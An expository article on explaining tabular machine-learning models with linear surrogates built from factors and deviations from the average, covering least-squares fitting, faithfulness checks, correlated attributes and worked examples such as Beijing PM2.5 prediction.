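# Explaining tabular models with linear factors and deviations from the average, and checking how faithful the explanation is

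## How to read an explanation made of factors and deviations from average

A linear factor explanation approximates the output of a complicated predictive model with a short sum. For each attribute of a case, such as a patient's age or the wind speed at a monitoring station, the explanation multiplies the attribute's difference from its dataset average by a fixed number. It then adds the results to an average prediction. The technique belongs to explainable AI, the branch of machine learning that aims to make trained systems understandable to people, and it applies to models with tabular input.

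### Tabular models and why they are hard to read

Each row of a table is one case and each column is one attribute. A tabular model predicts a further quantity from the attributes in a row, such as a patient's risk of diabetes, the price of a house or the concentration of a pollutant. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) lists bank transactions, credit histories, factory sensor logs, patient records and census data among the common sources of tables. For two decades the strongest predictors on such data were gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small branching rules. Tabular foundation models now rank ahead of them. These are neural networks trained in advance on many prediction tasks. Given a new table, they use its labelled rows as context to predict the unlabelled ones without further training.

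The three sizes of Kumo Tabular have about 27, 61 and 214 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which is too many for anyone to read through. Examining a model's internal workings helps only to a limited extent. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined three models with nearly the same classification accuracy (0.854 to 0.864) and found that they reach their answers differently. Two of them behave as if they took a weighted vote among rows of the table, while TabICLv2 compares a new row with an average representation of each class. These descriptions apply only to classification. When TabICLv2 predicted a number instead of a class, no simple rule reproduced its output.

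In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, the philosopher Páez takes his definition of opacity from work on computer simulations. He calls a process opaque when nobody can break the path from inputs to outputs into separate steps and judge each step acceptable.

An alternative to explaining a black box is to use a model simple enough to read. This usually reduces accuracy. In *Transferable XAI*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026) predicted fine-particle pollution in Beijing with a neural network that accounted for 76% of the variance in the measurements, against 67% for a linear model they fitted to the same measurements. The loss can also be small. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the black box reached an AUC of 0.917, and a readable model built from one curve per attribute reached 0.900. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks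 a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.) Whether a black box is worth using therefore has to be decided for each new table, and a surrogate is needed only if the black box is kept.

### The surrogate and its formula

A surrogate is a simpler model that mimics a complex one. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains that a user can reason with the surrogate directly instead of querying the original. Building a surrogate requires only the complex model's inputs and outputs. In *Incremental XAI*, for instance, Bo, Hao and Lim (2024) fit their surrogates by regression to the model's predictions rather than the true outcomes.

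Páez points out that this makes the surrogate unusual among simplified models. A toy model in physics or ecology has the same target as the full-scale model it simplifies, some phenomenon in the world, whereas a surrogate's target is another model. He adds the practical condition that users must recognise the attributes. A factor for "age" can explain something to a patient, but a factor for the 37th output of an earlier processing step can't.

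For a linear surrogate with *n* attributes, the formula that Wang and colleagues use is

$$\text{estimate} = \text{average term} + \sum_{r=1}^{n} \text{factor}_r \times (\text{value}_r - \text{average}_r)$$

The difference in brackets is the *deviation*, which is how far this case lies above or below the dataset average on one attribute. The *factor* is how much the estimate changes per unit of the attribute. Multiplying them gives the *contribution*, the part of the estimate credited to that attribute in this case. The *average term* is the surrogate's estimate for a case whose attributes all equal their averages, so that every deviation is zero. The factors and the average term stay the same from case to case, while the deviations and contributions change.

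### A worked case: fine particles in Beijing

In a user study, Wang and colleagues taught participants the formula with an example from their pollution data. The model, a neural network, predicts the concentration of PM2.5, airborne particles no more than 2.5 micrometres across, from the levels of four gases and the wind speed. Concentrations are in micrograms per cubic metre, and wind speed is in metres per second. The last column below is an addition to their screen and gives the product of the displayed numbers.

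| Attribute | Value | Average | Deviation | Factor | Contribution shown | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide (SO2) | 19 | 28 | −9 | 0.3 | −2.8 | −2.7 |
| Nitrogen dioxide (NO2) | 118 | 85 | 33 | 1 | 32 | 33 |
| Carbon monoxide (CO) | 6,800 | 2,668 | 4,132 | 0.04 | 148 | 165.3 |
| Ozone (O3) | 2 | 41 | −39 | 0.3 | −12 | −11.7 |
| Wind speed | 1.3 | 1.4 | −0.1 | −1.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
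| Average term | | | | | 199 | 199 |
| Surrogate's estimate | | | | | 364 | 383 |

The model's own prediction for this case is 377.

The sign of a contribution depends on the signs of both the factor and the deviation from average. In this case, a reader who looked only at the factors would get the direction wrong for both sulphur dioxide and wind speed. Sulphur dioxide has a positive factor, but its level is below average, so it lowers the estimate by 2.8. Wind speed has a negative factor and is also slightly below average, so it raises the estimate slightly.

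The size of a factor is just as easy to misread, because it depends on the unit. Carbon monoxide has the smallest factor in the table but by far the largest contribution, about nine tenths of the distance from the average term to the estimate. Its values in the dataset run from 100 to 10,000, whereas wind speed runs from 0 to 10. If the table gave carbon monoxide in milligrams, the factor would be about 36 and the contribution would still be 148. When attributes have different units, comparing their contributions is therefore a better way to judge which matters most in a given case than comparing their factors, which is of little use. Wang and colleagues evidently expected people to confuse factors with contributions, since one of their screening statements claims that each additional unit of nitrogen dioxide raises PM2.5 by about 32, which is the contribution rather than the factor of 1.

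The numbers in the table also do not quite add up because the screen rounds them, though participants could hover over them to see exact values. The discrepancy is trivial for most rows, but it is 17 micrograms for carbon monoxide. The displayed factor of 0.04 can stand for anything between 0.035 and 0.045, so with a deviation of 4,132 the contribution could be anywhere from 145 to 186. (The table's contribution of 148 implies a factor of about 0.0358.) The total computed by hand is 383, which is 6 above the model's prediction, while the surrogate's actual estimate is 13 below it. Rounding alone therefore makes the surrogate seem to overestimate the model's prediction when it actually underestimates it. A designer who wants people to do the arithmetic should print more digits wherever deviations are large.

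The difference of −13 between 364 and 377 is the *gap*, which the screen shows as "3.6% Lower". The contributions fully account for the surrogate's estimate but leave 13 micrograms of the model's prediction unexplained. Wang and colleagues also sketch a layout with an extra "faithfulness correction" row, which would be +13 here, to bring the column's total to the model's prediction. This row makes the sum match but explains nothing, because it is only the amount the factors missed. Their participants did not report being confused by seeing two different predictions side by side, which is some reason to leave the gap visible.

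The gap also varies from case to case, so a small gap in one is poor evidence about the next. In another of their examples, the surrogate's estimate of the coarser particles known as PM10 is 271, which is 12% below the model's 309.

The PM2.5 factors above form a *global* surrogate because they apply to every hour in the dataset. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that a global surrogate can hide regimes in which the model behaves differently. A *group* surrogate divides the cases by a simple rule, such as whether a house is larger than a certain size, and has separate factors for each group. A *local* surrogate is fitted to cases similar to the one being explained, and its factors apply only to that case.

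### Faithfulness, accuracy and causation

The tutorial explains the sulphur dioxide (SO2) factor to participants as a rise of approximately 0.3 in PM2.5 concentration for each additional microgram of SO2. The factor itself supports only a much narrower claim, that the surrogate's estimate rises by 0.3 when someone adds 1 to the SO2 entry and leaves the other entries alone. To apply the factor to the air itself, a reader has to assume that the surrogate matches the model, that the model matches the world, and that changing the attribute would change the outcome. Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold.

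Whether the surrogate matches the model is a question of faithfulness, the only one of these questions on which the explanation offers evidence. Checking it requires no new pollution measurements. One way is to run the model on a set of cases and compare its predictions with the surrogate's estimates, as Wang and colleagues did for their PM2.5 surrogate (R² of 0.89, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Another is to enter 20 for SO2 instead of 19 and see whether the model's prediction rises by about 0.3. It may not, because a neural network can respond strongly to sulphur dioxide on some days and hardly at all on others, while the surrogate uses the same factor for every day.

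Accuracy is how closely the model's predictions match the measurements. The tutorial screen shows no measured PM2.5 for the case above, so we can't tell whether 377 was a good prediction. Suppose the monitor had read 364. The surrogate's value would match the measurement exactly but still differ from the model's prediction by 13 micrograms, so the match would not make it a better explanation of the model. The surrogate's error relative to the measurement is its gap from the model plus the model's own error, and the two can add up or cancel.

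*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows that a linear surrogate can closely match a model's predictions but be much less accurate than the model. Eshbaugh trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. The surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92. Against the true costs, its R² was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for an ordinary linear model fitted directly to the costs. The surrogate could do worse than the ordinary linear model because it was fitted without the true costs, so it cannot correct the network's mistakes and will reproduce some of them.

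In his second example, he trained a network on California house prices using only districts in the middle 80% of incomes, then tested it on the richest tenth as well. The network was much less accurate among the richest tenth, but a reader who tracked only faithfulness would have missed this, because a linear surrogate matched the network's predictions about equally closely in both groups (R² of roughly 0.65). The surrogate's typical error about actual prices was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle range, but 0.086 smaller among the richest tenth because the network's predictions had become so much worse.

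Even an accurate model does not show which attributes cause the outcome it predicts. Páez observes that most machine-learning models are built to detect correlations useful for prediction, which does not require knowing the causal structure behind them. Qu and colleagues train Kumo Tabular on artificial tables in which an attribute can be a cause or an effect of the quantity to predict, and some influences have no column at all. All of these can leave patterns that help prediction. For example, Wang and colleagues include chest pain as an attribute in their model of heart disease. Chest pain is informative because heart disease causes it, so a painkiller that removed the pain would lower the model's predicted risk without treating the disease.

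The pollution attributes have a similar problem. The tutorial describes sulphur dioxide as a gas from burning fuels and carbon monoxide as a gas from motor vehicles, and both kinds of burning also emit particles. A high carbon monoxide reading is thus a good sign of heavy traffic and dirty air. But filtering carbon monoxide out of the exhaust and leaving the soot would not remove the 148 micrograms of particles listed for it in the contribution column. Sulphur dioxide probably does have a causal effect, since some of it turns into sulphate particles in the atmosphere, but the factor of 0.3 is not an estimate of that effect because it also reflects everything that tends to accompany the gas. Finding out what cutting sulphur emissions would achieve would require studying cases in which emissions changed, for instance when a power station switched fuel.

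Wang and colleagues assume that the relations in the model match those in the real world, and discuss what happens if they don't. Unrepresentative data, outliers or a poor choice of attributes can lead a model to pick up spurious relations, which a faithful surrogate will pass on. Experts may notice that a factor contradicts what they know and lose trust in the explanation, but users without that background have nothing to check it against. These users can learn the factors correctly, predict the model's output well, and still be wrong about what causes pollution or disease.

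## Fitting the factors to the model's predictions

The factors in a table like the one for Beijing come from an ordinary linear regression on the model's predictions. An analyst proceeds in this order:

1. Choose a set of inputs, usually rows of the dataset.
2. Run the model on each input and record its prediction.
3. Choose the few attributes that the explanation will use.
4. Find the average term and the factors that make the average squared gap as small as possible.

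Bo and colleagues did this for house prices in King County, Washington. Their table had 21,613 sales with 22 attributes, but they kept only four (number of bathrooms, living area, grade and age) to limit how much people had to take in. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 80% of the sales, and then fitted a global surrogate to the forest's predictions. The surrogate can also be fitted to predictions for rows with no measured outcome.

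When the gaps are squared, one gap of 20 counts as much as four gaps of 10, so a few cases with large gaps can noticeably change the factors. But squared error has an exact solution that takes only a few lines to derive.

### The least-squares solution

Write *f*(**x**) for the model's prediction on a case with attribute values **x**, **x̄** for the attributes' averages, *a* for the average term and **w** for the list of factors. If E stands for the average over the chosen inputs, the quantity to minimise is

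$$E\big[(f(\mathbf{x}) - a - \mathbf{w}^\top(\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}))^2\big]$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each unknown is zero. For *a*, this gives *a* = E[*f*(**x**)], the model's average prediction, because the deviations themselves average zero. For each factor it gives

$$E\big[(x_r-\bar{x}_r)\,(f(\mathbf{x}) - a - \mathbf{w}^\top(\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}))\big] = 0$$

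The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations, and it is positive when they tend to rise together. In that notation the equations for all the factors become Cov(**x**) **w** = Cov(**x**, *f*(**x**)), and so

$$\mathbf{w} = \mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{x})^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{x}, f(\mathbf{x}))$$

Here Cov(**x**) is the square table of covariances between the attributes, with their variances on the diagonal. With a single attribute, the factor is its covariance with the prediction divided by its variance. Wang and colleagues used a general-purpose numerical optimiser, starting from small random factors. For plain squared error, the optimiser should reach the same answer as the formula, because the error has only one minimum unless some attribute is an exact linear combination of the others.

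The same equations imply that the gaps average zero and are uncorrelated with every attribute in the surrogate. The gaps therefore have no straight-line trend that a different factor could capture, though they can still follow a curved pattern.

None of this requires the model to be linear. White (1980), in *Using Least Squares to Approximate Unknown Regression Functions*, treated regression as a way to approximate a function of unknown shape. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) built on that work in *Models as Approximations, Part I*. They define the factors as those of the best linear approximation, meaning the linear function with the smallest average squared distance from the true one over a given distribution of inputs. This approximation can still be poor, and a different linear function may have a smaller worst-case gap.

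Their framework also shows how a surrogate relates to a linear regression on the real outcomes *y*. Subtracting one solution from the other gives

$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{outcomes}} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{surrogate}} = \mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{x})^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{x},\, y - f(\mathbf{x}))$$

The two sets of factors are the same if and only if the model's errors have no linear trend in any attribute. In Eshbaugh's insurance example, the surrogate was worse at predicting costs than an ordinary linear regression, probably because the network's errors had such a trend or its predictions were too high or too low on average.

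### A worked example, and what happens when the inputs move

Suppose the model computes *f*(*x*) = *x*² and the chosen inputs are 0, 2 and 4. The average input is 2 and the average prediction is 20/3, or about 6.67.

| Input | Deviation | Model's prediction | Deviation × prediction | Surrogate's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1.33 | −1.33 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6.67 | 2.67 |
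| 4 | 2 | 16 | 32 | 14.67 | −1.33 |

The products add up to 32 and the squared deviations to 8, so the factor is 32/8 = 4. The squared gaps total 10.67, while the predictions' squared distances from their own average total 138.67. R² is therefore 1 − 10.67/138.67, or 0.92.

The gaps average zero and have no linear trend, as the derivation requires. But they still form a clear pattern, with the surrogate too high in the middle and too low at both ends. One estimate is also negative, although the model's output can never be negative.

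Now keep the model and change only the inputs:

| Inputs | Factor | Average term |
|---|---|---|
| −2, 0, 2 | 0 | 2.67 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 4 | 6.67 |
| 4, 6, 8 | 12 | 38.67 |

A reader would conclude from the top row that *x* has no effect on the model, and from the bottom row that it has a strong effect. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives an example of this with continuous inputs. The best-fitting line through *x*² has slope 0 if the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, slope 1 if they run from 0 to 1, and slope −1 if they run from −1 to 0.

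Buja and colleagues state that the factors depend on the distribution of inputs if and only if the function is nonlinear. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) warns against ignoring that distribution when a straight line is the wrong shape. Two hospitals that use the same risk model could publish different factors for age because one has older patients, and neither would be wrong. With several attributes, the cause can be hard to find. The two groups of patients might have the same average and range for every attribute but differ in which values occur together, and Buja and colleagues note that summaries of each attribute alone would not reveal this.

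The rule can also serve as a test. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) calls a regression well specified when its result stays the same for every acceptable distribution of inputs. An analyst can refit the surrogate on, say, only the older patients and only the younger ones. If the factors differ by more than chance would explain, the model is not linear over the full range. Similar factors are weaker evidence that it is linear, because both subsets may happen to give the same line. A narrow range also makes almost any smooth model look linear.

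### When a factor equals the model's average slope

It is tempting to read a factor as the model's typical slope, the amount its prediction changes per unit of the attribute, averaged over cases. For one kind of input this reading is exactly right. Let *x* follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with density *p* and variance σ². The derivative of that density is *p*′(*x*) = −(*x* − *x̄*) *p*(*x*)/σ², and so integration by parts gives

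$$\mathrm{Cov}(x, f(x)) = \int (x-\bar{x})\,f(x)\,p(x)\,dx = -\sigma^2\!\int f(x)\,p'(x)\,dx = \sigma^2\!\int f'(x)\,p(x)\,dx$$

Dividing by the variance leaves *w* = E[*f*′(*x*)], the average slope. This identity is called Stein's lemma. It requires *f* to be smooth and to grow slowly enough that the integrals converge.

In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) used the version for several attributes to study inputs scattered around a single case. They proved that a linear surrogate fitted to the model's predictions gives the same factors as an average of the model's gradients (its slopes in every attribute). The proof allows the attributes to be correlated, and the algebra is the same if the Gaussian covers a whole population. *GLIME* (2023) derives the same identity and adds that the factors become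 more local as the spread of the inputs shrinks, approaching the slope at one point as the spread goes to zero.

The slope of *x*² is 2*x*, so Gaussian inputs centred on 2 give a factor of 4, as the inputs 0, 2 and 4 did. Any set of inputs symmetric around 2 would do the same. The inputs 0, 1 and 5 also average 2 but are not symmetric around it. The model's average slope over them is still 4, but the least-squares factor is 74/14, or about 5.29, because the outlying input, 5, is on a steep part of the curve and strongly affects the fitted line.

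Real attributes are often lopsided in this way. In the Beijing data, the average carbon monoxide level is about a quarter of the maximum, which suggests a long upper tail. For such attributes, the average slope is a rough guide to what the factor means, and it may be quite inaccurate if the model is strongly curved.

Averaging slopes does not work for random forests because their predictions move in steps. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it does not exist, so the average would be zero for every attribute. Least squares still works because it uses only predictions. With one Gaussian attribute, each jump adds its height times the density of inputs at that point to the fitted slope, so jumps count more where cases are common.

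### Real or synthetic inputs, and how many

Fitting the surrogate to rows of the dataset gives factors that describe the model on real cases, but the analyst has to accept the correlations and gaps in coverage in those rows. Synthetic inputs remove that limit. An analyst can draw each attribute independently, in which case Cov(**x**) is zero off the diagonal and each factor is the attribute's covariance with the prediction divided by the attribute's variance. However, independent draws also produce cases that never occur, such as a house with one bathroom and ten thousand square feet of living space. The model had no training data for such cases and may predict almost anything for them, and the factors will partly reflect those predictions. Real rows are the safer default when the explanation is for people dealing with real cases.

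The number of inputs matters even though the model's predictions contain no noise. Buja and colleagues illustrate this with two samples of five points that lie exactly on the same smooth curve. The lines fitted to the two samples differ because each sample covers different parts of the curve. If the curve were a straight line, both samples would give the same fit.

The standard errors that regression software prints by default can be wrong for a surrogate, because the default formula counts curvature as random noise. Buja and colleagues compared default and robust standard errors using real outcomes from 505 census tracts in Los Angeles. The robust standard error was 1.84 times the default one for the share of industrial buildings and 0.58 times for median income. They recommend either the robust formula or the bootstrap, which refits the regression on many random resamples of whole rows.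 Both remain valid in large samples when the response is a fixed nonlinear function, as it is for a surrogate. If the surrogate only has to describe the rows at hand, there is no sampling error to estimate.

Larger samples are easy to get with synthetic inputs, but they require more runs of the model. Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound for their Gaussian setting in which halving the tolerated error in the factors requires about four times as many inputs. Their experiments needed far fewer inputs than the bound specifies.

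### Correlated attributes and attributes left out

Correlation between attributes makes individual factors unstable. Scale two attributes so that each has a variance of 1, call their correlation ρ, and let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be their covariances with the prediction. The solution for the first factor is

$$w_1 = \frac{c_1 - \rho\,c_2}{1-\rho^2}$$

When ρ is 0.95, the denominator is 0.0975, so a difference of 0.01 in *c*₁ between two samples changes the factor by about 0.10. The other factor changes by nearly as much in the opposite direction, so the estimates barely change for cases in which the two attributes rise and fall together. When the correlation is exactly 1, the denominator is zero and infinitely many pairs of factors give identical estimates, so regression theory has to exclude that case.

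Least squares can give a large factor to an attribute that the model ignores. In the earlier example of *f*(*x*) = *x*² on the inputs 0, 2 and 4, adding a column *z* with the values 0, 0 and 1 gives *x* a factor of 2 and *z* a factor of 8, and the surrogate reproduces all three predictions exactly. Three adjustable numbers can always match three cases, but a thousand copies of each case would lead to the same factors. The column *z* marks the case where the curve is steepest, so its factor makes up for the curvature that a straight line in *x* misses. Changing *z* and running the model again would leave the prediction unchanged. This could not happen with Gaussian inputs, because by Stein's lemma each factor would then equal the model's average slope in that attribute, which is zero for an ignored attribute.

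Leaving an attribute out has a predictable effect on those that stay. With two attributes, the least-squares equation for the first is Cov(*x*₁, *f*) = *w*₁ Var(*x*₁) + *w*₂ Cov(*x*₁, *x*₂). A surrogate that uses *x*₁ alone has the factor Cov(*x*₁, *f*)/Var(*x*₁), so dividing by the variance gives

$$w_1^{\text{alone}} = w_1 + w_2\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_1,x_2)}{\mathrm{Var}(x_1)}$$

The fraction is how much *x*₂ rises on average per unit of *x*₁. In the example above, *z* rises by 0.25 per unit of *x*. Dropping *z* therefore changes the factor for *x* from 2 to 2 + 8 × 0.25 = 4, the value from the original fit.

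A house-price model might add $10,000 per bathroom and $100,000 per thousand square feet, in a town where houses have 400 more square feet for each extra bathroom. A surrogate without floor area would have a factor of $10,000 + 0.4 × $100,000 = $50,000 per bathroom. That factor is right for comparing typical houses in the town when floor area is unknown, but five times too large for an owner who wants to know how the model would respond to a new bathroom in the existing space.

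Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by training each neural network on only five or six attributes and using the same ones in its surrogate, which therefore omitted nothing that the network used. This restriction may reduce accuracy, and the choice of attributes can also affect how linear the network is. A Beijing network trained with ozone as an attribute had an R² of 0.76 against measured PM2.5, and its surrogate had an R² of 0.89 against the network. With temperature in place of ozone, these values were 0.73 and 0.99. The network with ozone also had to predict PM10, so the change of attribute may not fully explain the differences. Still, the comparison suggests trying a few sets of attributes before settling on a model that is harder to explain.

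### Penalties for using many attributes

An analyst can add a penalty to the squared error instead of picking attributes by hand. The penalty is usually λ times the sum of the factors' absolute values. This L1 penalty sets small factors to exactly zero, and a larger λ removes more of them. It also shrinks the remaining factors. In the *x*² example on 0, 2 and 4, a λ of 4 lowers the factor from 4 to 3.25, and any λ above 21.3 lowers it to zero. The remaining factors therefore understate the model's response, which matters if people will calculate with them.

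An easy remedy is to use the penalty only for selection and then refit the chosen attributes without it. LIME, a popular method for explaining single predictions, used a similar two-stage procedure as originally published, selecting the top few attributes and then computing their weights by least squares.

The penalty also depends on units, because the factors do. The same λ penalises carbon monoxide a thousand times more heavily when it is measured in milligrams than in micrograms. Dividing each attribute by its standard deviation before fitting removes this dependence. When two attributes are strongly correlated, the penalty may keep one and drop the other because of small differences in the sample. The factor for the kept attribute then includes part of the other's effect, as if the analyst had removed the other by hand.

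Bo et al. and Wang et al. instead apply L1 penalties to the differences between related sets of factors, so that people have fewer changes to learn. Wang et al. chose values of λ from 0.1 to 100 across four applications, so a value that works for one table is little help in choosing one for another table.

### Fitting a risk as a probability or as log-odds

A model of disease risk usually produces a probability *p*. The analyst can fit the factors to *p* or to its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Factors on the probability scale are easy to read because they are in percentage points per unit of the feature, such as a year of age. On the log-odds scale, a factor of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.72 for each one-unit increase in the feature, which raises a risk of 50% to 73% but a risk of 2% to only 5.3%.

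Many classifiers behave more like the log-odds version, with effects that taper off as the predicted probability nears 0 or 1. Bo and colleagues cite this as a reason to prefer models that predict a quantity. For heart disease, they treated the random forest's confidence as a continuous risk score and fitted the surrogate directly to that score. They add that the logistic curve, which converts log-odds back into a probability, distorts the factors, but that the factors' direction and size remain informative.

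If most predictions lie between about 20% and 80%, the logistic curve is close to a straight line, and the choice between probabilities and log-odds hardly matters. Outside that range, log-odds usually suit the model's shape better, but squared error then gives weight to differences that few people care about. The difference between risks of 0.01% and 0.1% is about as large in log-odds as the difference between 50% and 91%. A random forest can also output exactly 0 or 1 when all its trees agree, and the log-odds are then infinite unless the analyst caps them. The probability scale seems better for a lay audience, provided someone checks the low-risk and high-risk cases separately, because the surrogate may even produce a risk below zero there.

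### An older use in computer simulation

Engineers were fitting linear regressions to the output of complicated simulations of physical systems long before anyone needed to explain a neural network. They wanted to find out which uncertain inputs mattered most, which is known as sensitivity analysis. *Sensitivity Analysis References*, the reference list for the simulation software GoldSim, includes a 1985 FORTRAN program and user's guide by Iman and colleagues for computing standardised regression coefficients, issued under a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission report number. It also includes a 2002 article by Saltelli and Tarantola on safety assessments for nuclear waste disposal.

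The procedure is the one at the start of this section. The analyst draws inputs from their plausible ranges, runs the simulation on each draw and fits a linear regression to the results. Multiplying each factor by its input's standard deviation and dividing by the output's standard deviation gives the standardised coefficient:

$$\beta_r = w_r\,\frac{\mathrm{sd}(x_r)}{\mathrm{sd}(f(\mathbf{x}))}$$

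The standardized coefficient is the number of standard deviations by which the estimate changes when the input rises by one standard deviation. The units cancel, so carbon monoxide gets the same coefficient in micrograms as in milligrams. For *x*² fitted at *x* = 0, 2 and 4, the slope is 4 and the standard deviations of *x* and *x*² are 1.63 and 6.80, so the coefficient is 4 × 1.63/6.80 = 0.96. Its square is 0.92, which equals R². With several uncorrelated inputs, the squared coefficients add up to R², and each is that input's share of the output's variance.

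*Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* (2015) considers standardised coefficients valid when the function is smooth and either only rises or only falls as each input increases. The curve *x*² on inputs from −1 to 1 breaks that condition and gets a coefficient of zero, although *x* determines the output completely. Helton and Davis compared standardised coefficients with several other measures on linear, monotonic and nonmonotonic test problems.

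The usual check is R². According to the description of *SimLab 1.1, Software for Sensitivity and Uncertainty Analysis, tool for sound modelling*, the validity of the coefficients depends on how well the regression reproduces the original model. *Application of Stochastic and Deterministic Techniques for Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity Analysis* (2019), on energy systems, recommends the coefficients when R² is high. When it is low, the paper recommends computing them after replacing every value with its rank. Both sources treat trust in the coefficients as a matter of degree, which seems more sensible than a single cut-off. At an R² of 0.9, the factors leave a tenth of the variance in the model's output unexplained. For the diabetes surrogate of Wang and colleagues, with an R² of 0.72, they leave more than a quarter unexplained.

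Ranks would be of little use in an explanation, because multiplying and adding them would give a position in an ordering instead of a concentration or a price. R² is also a less reliable safeguard for real tables than for simulations. Simulation analysts usually draw their inputs independently, so an input that the program ignores gets a coefficient close to zero. In a real table the attributes are correlated, and the surrogate with the column *z* had an R² of 1 even though it gave a factor of 8 to an attribute the model never used. On such data, a high R² supports the surrogate's estimates for similar cases, but each factor has to be checked separately by changing that attribute alone and running the model again.

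## Measuring each attribute from its average

Least squares gives the same factors whether an analyst measures ozone from zero, from its average or from any other level. The starting level changes only the sizes of the contributions and the constant they are added to. Both matter to a reader because they determine what the explanation compares the case with.

### Removing the intercept

Regression software usually returns a surrogate in this form:

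$$\text{estimate} = \text{intercept} + \sum_r \text{factor}_r \times \text{value}_r$$

Wang and colleagues get from there to deviations in two steps. They first apply the formula to a case with average values throughout, which gives the average term:

$$\text{average term} = \text{intercept} + \sum_r \text{factor}_r \times \text{average}_r$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first cancels the intercept:

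$$\text{estimate} - \text{average term} = \sum_r \text{factor}_r \times (\text{value}_r - \text{average}_r)$$

The factors are the same numbers as before, every estimate is the same, and nobody has to refit anything.

They do this because lay users find an intercept confusing. A designer can call it an arbitrary adjustment or explain it as the estimate for a case with zero in every column, but the second explanation doesn't help if such a case makes no sense. Suppose a surrogate for diabetes risk adds 0.5 percentage points per year of age and 1 point per unit of body mass index (BMI). If the patients average 50 years and a BMI of 27, and the average term is 20%, the intercept is 20 − 25 − 27 = −32%, a negative risk for an impossible patient whose age and BMI are both zero. With deviations from the average, the estimate for a 60-year-old with a BMI of 30 starts at 20%, gains 5 points for age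 and 3 for BMI, and ends at 28%.

Zero is a meaningful baseline in some tables. The intercept of the Beijing surrogate is between about −11 and 2 micrograms, depending on how one reverses the rounding of the displayed numbers. This is the surrogate's prediction for still air with none of the four gases. Almost no particles is a sensible prediction for such air, even though no hour in the data was that clean.

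Another advantage of deviations, which also applies to the Beijing table, is that factor times deviation stays the same when an attribute is standardised (its mean is subtracted and the result is divided by its standard deviation). The tutorial *Explaining Linear Models* fits a line that predicts the risk of default from one attribute, which it treats as income, and explains the prediction for an applicant with a low value. It then standardises the attribute and refits the line, which leaves the prediction unchanged. Factor times deviation is 0.39 in both fits, but factor times value changes from −1.15 to 0.39, so the applicant's income appears to lower the risk in the first fit and raise it in the second.

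Changing the unit doesn't change factor times deviation, as with carbon monoxide in milligrams. Shifting the zero point doesn't change it either, because subtracting the average cancels the shift. For example, if a temperature is 10 °C, the average is 15 °C and the factor is 2 per degree Celsius, factor times value is 20 in Celsius but about 56 in Fahrenheit. Factor times deviation is −10 on both scales.

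### The average term and the average case

The average term is the mean of the model's predictions, not its prediction for a case with average values. In the earlier fit to *x*², the mean prediction was 6.67, while the prediction for the average case was 4. The two are equal only if the model is linear or the effects of its curves cancel out.

For a smooth model of one attribute, the difference is roughly half the model's curvature times the attribute's variance:

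$$E[f(x)] - f(\bar{x}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,f''(\bar{x})\,\mathrm{Var}(x)$$

Interactions can make a model's mean prediction differ from its prediction at the average attribute values, even when the model is linear in each attribute. If a model multiplies floor area by a local price per square foot, its mean prediction exceeds its prediction for the average house by the covariance of area and price. This covariance is positive when larger houses tend to be in more expensive districts.

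The scale of the prediction also matters, because converting average log-odds to a probability does not generally give the average probability. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, give an example in which the log-odds of default are 0 or 4 with equal probability. The average log-odds are 2, which corresponds to a risk of 88%, but the average of the two risks, 50% and 98%, is 74%. A surrogate fitted to log-odds would have an average term of 2, and a designer who converted it to 88% and labelled it "average risk" would overstate the average risk by 14 points.

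"Average prediction" is therefore an accurate label for the average term, unlike "prediction for an average patient", if the surrogate predicts on the displayed scale and the averages come from the same rows as the fit. An analyst who fits the surrogate on 80% of the table but displays averages from all of it has to recompute the constant, which will no longer exactly equal the mean prediction for either set.

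### Yes-or-no attributes and skewed attributes

The average of a yes-or-no attribute, coded as 1 and 0, is the share of cases with a yes. Suppose 30% of patients have chest pain and its factor is 20 percentage points of risk. A patient with chest pain has a deviation of 0.7 and a contribution of +14 points, while a patient without it has a deviation of −0.3 and a contribution of −6 points. The difference is 20 points, which matches the factor. But some readers will be puzzled that the absence of a symptom has a contribution, and that the deviations are fractions when a patient either has chest pain or doesn't. The contributions look more natural for rare attributes. If only 1% of patients had chest pain, they would be +19.8 and −0.2 points.

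An alternative is to measure such an attribute from "no". The contributions become 20 and 0, and the constant falls by 6 points to keep the total the same. This is probably easier to explain for symptoms, but it is less suitable for attributes such as sex, where neither value is an obvious default.

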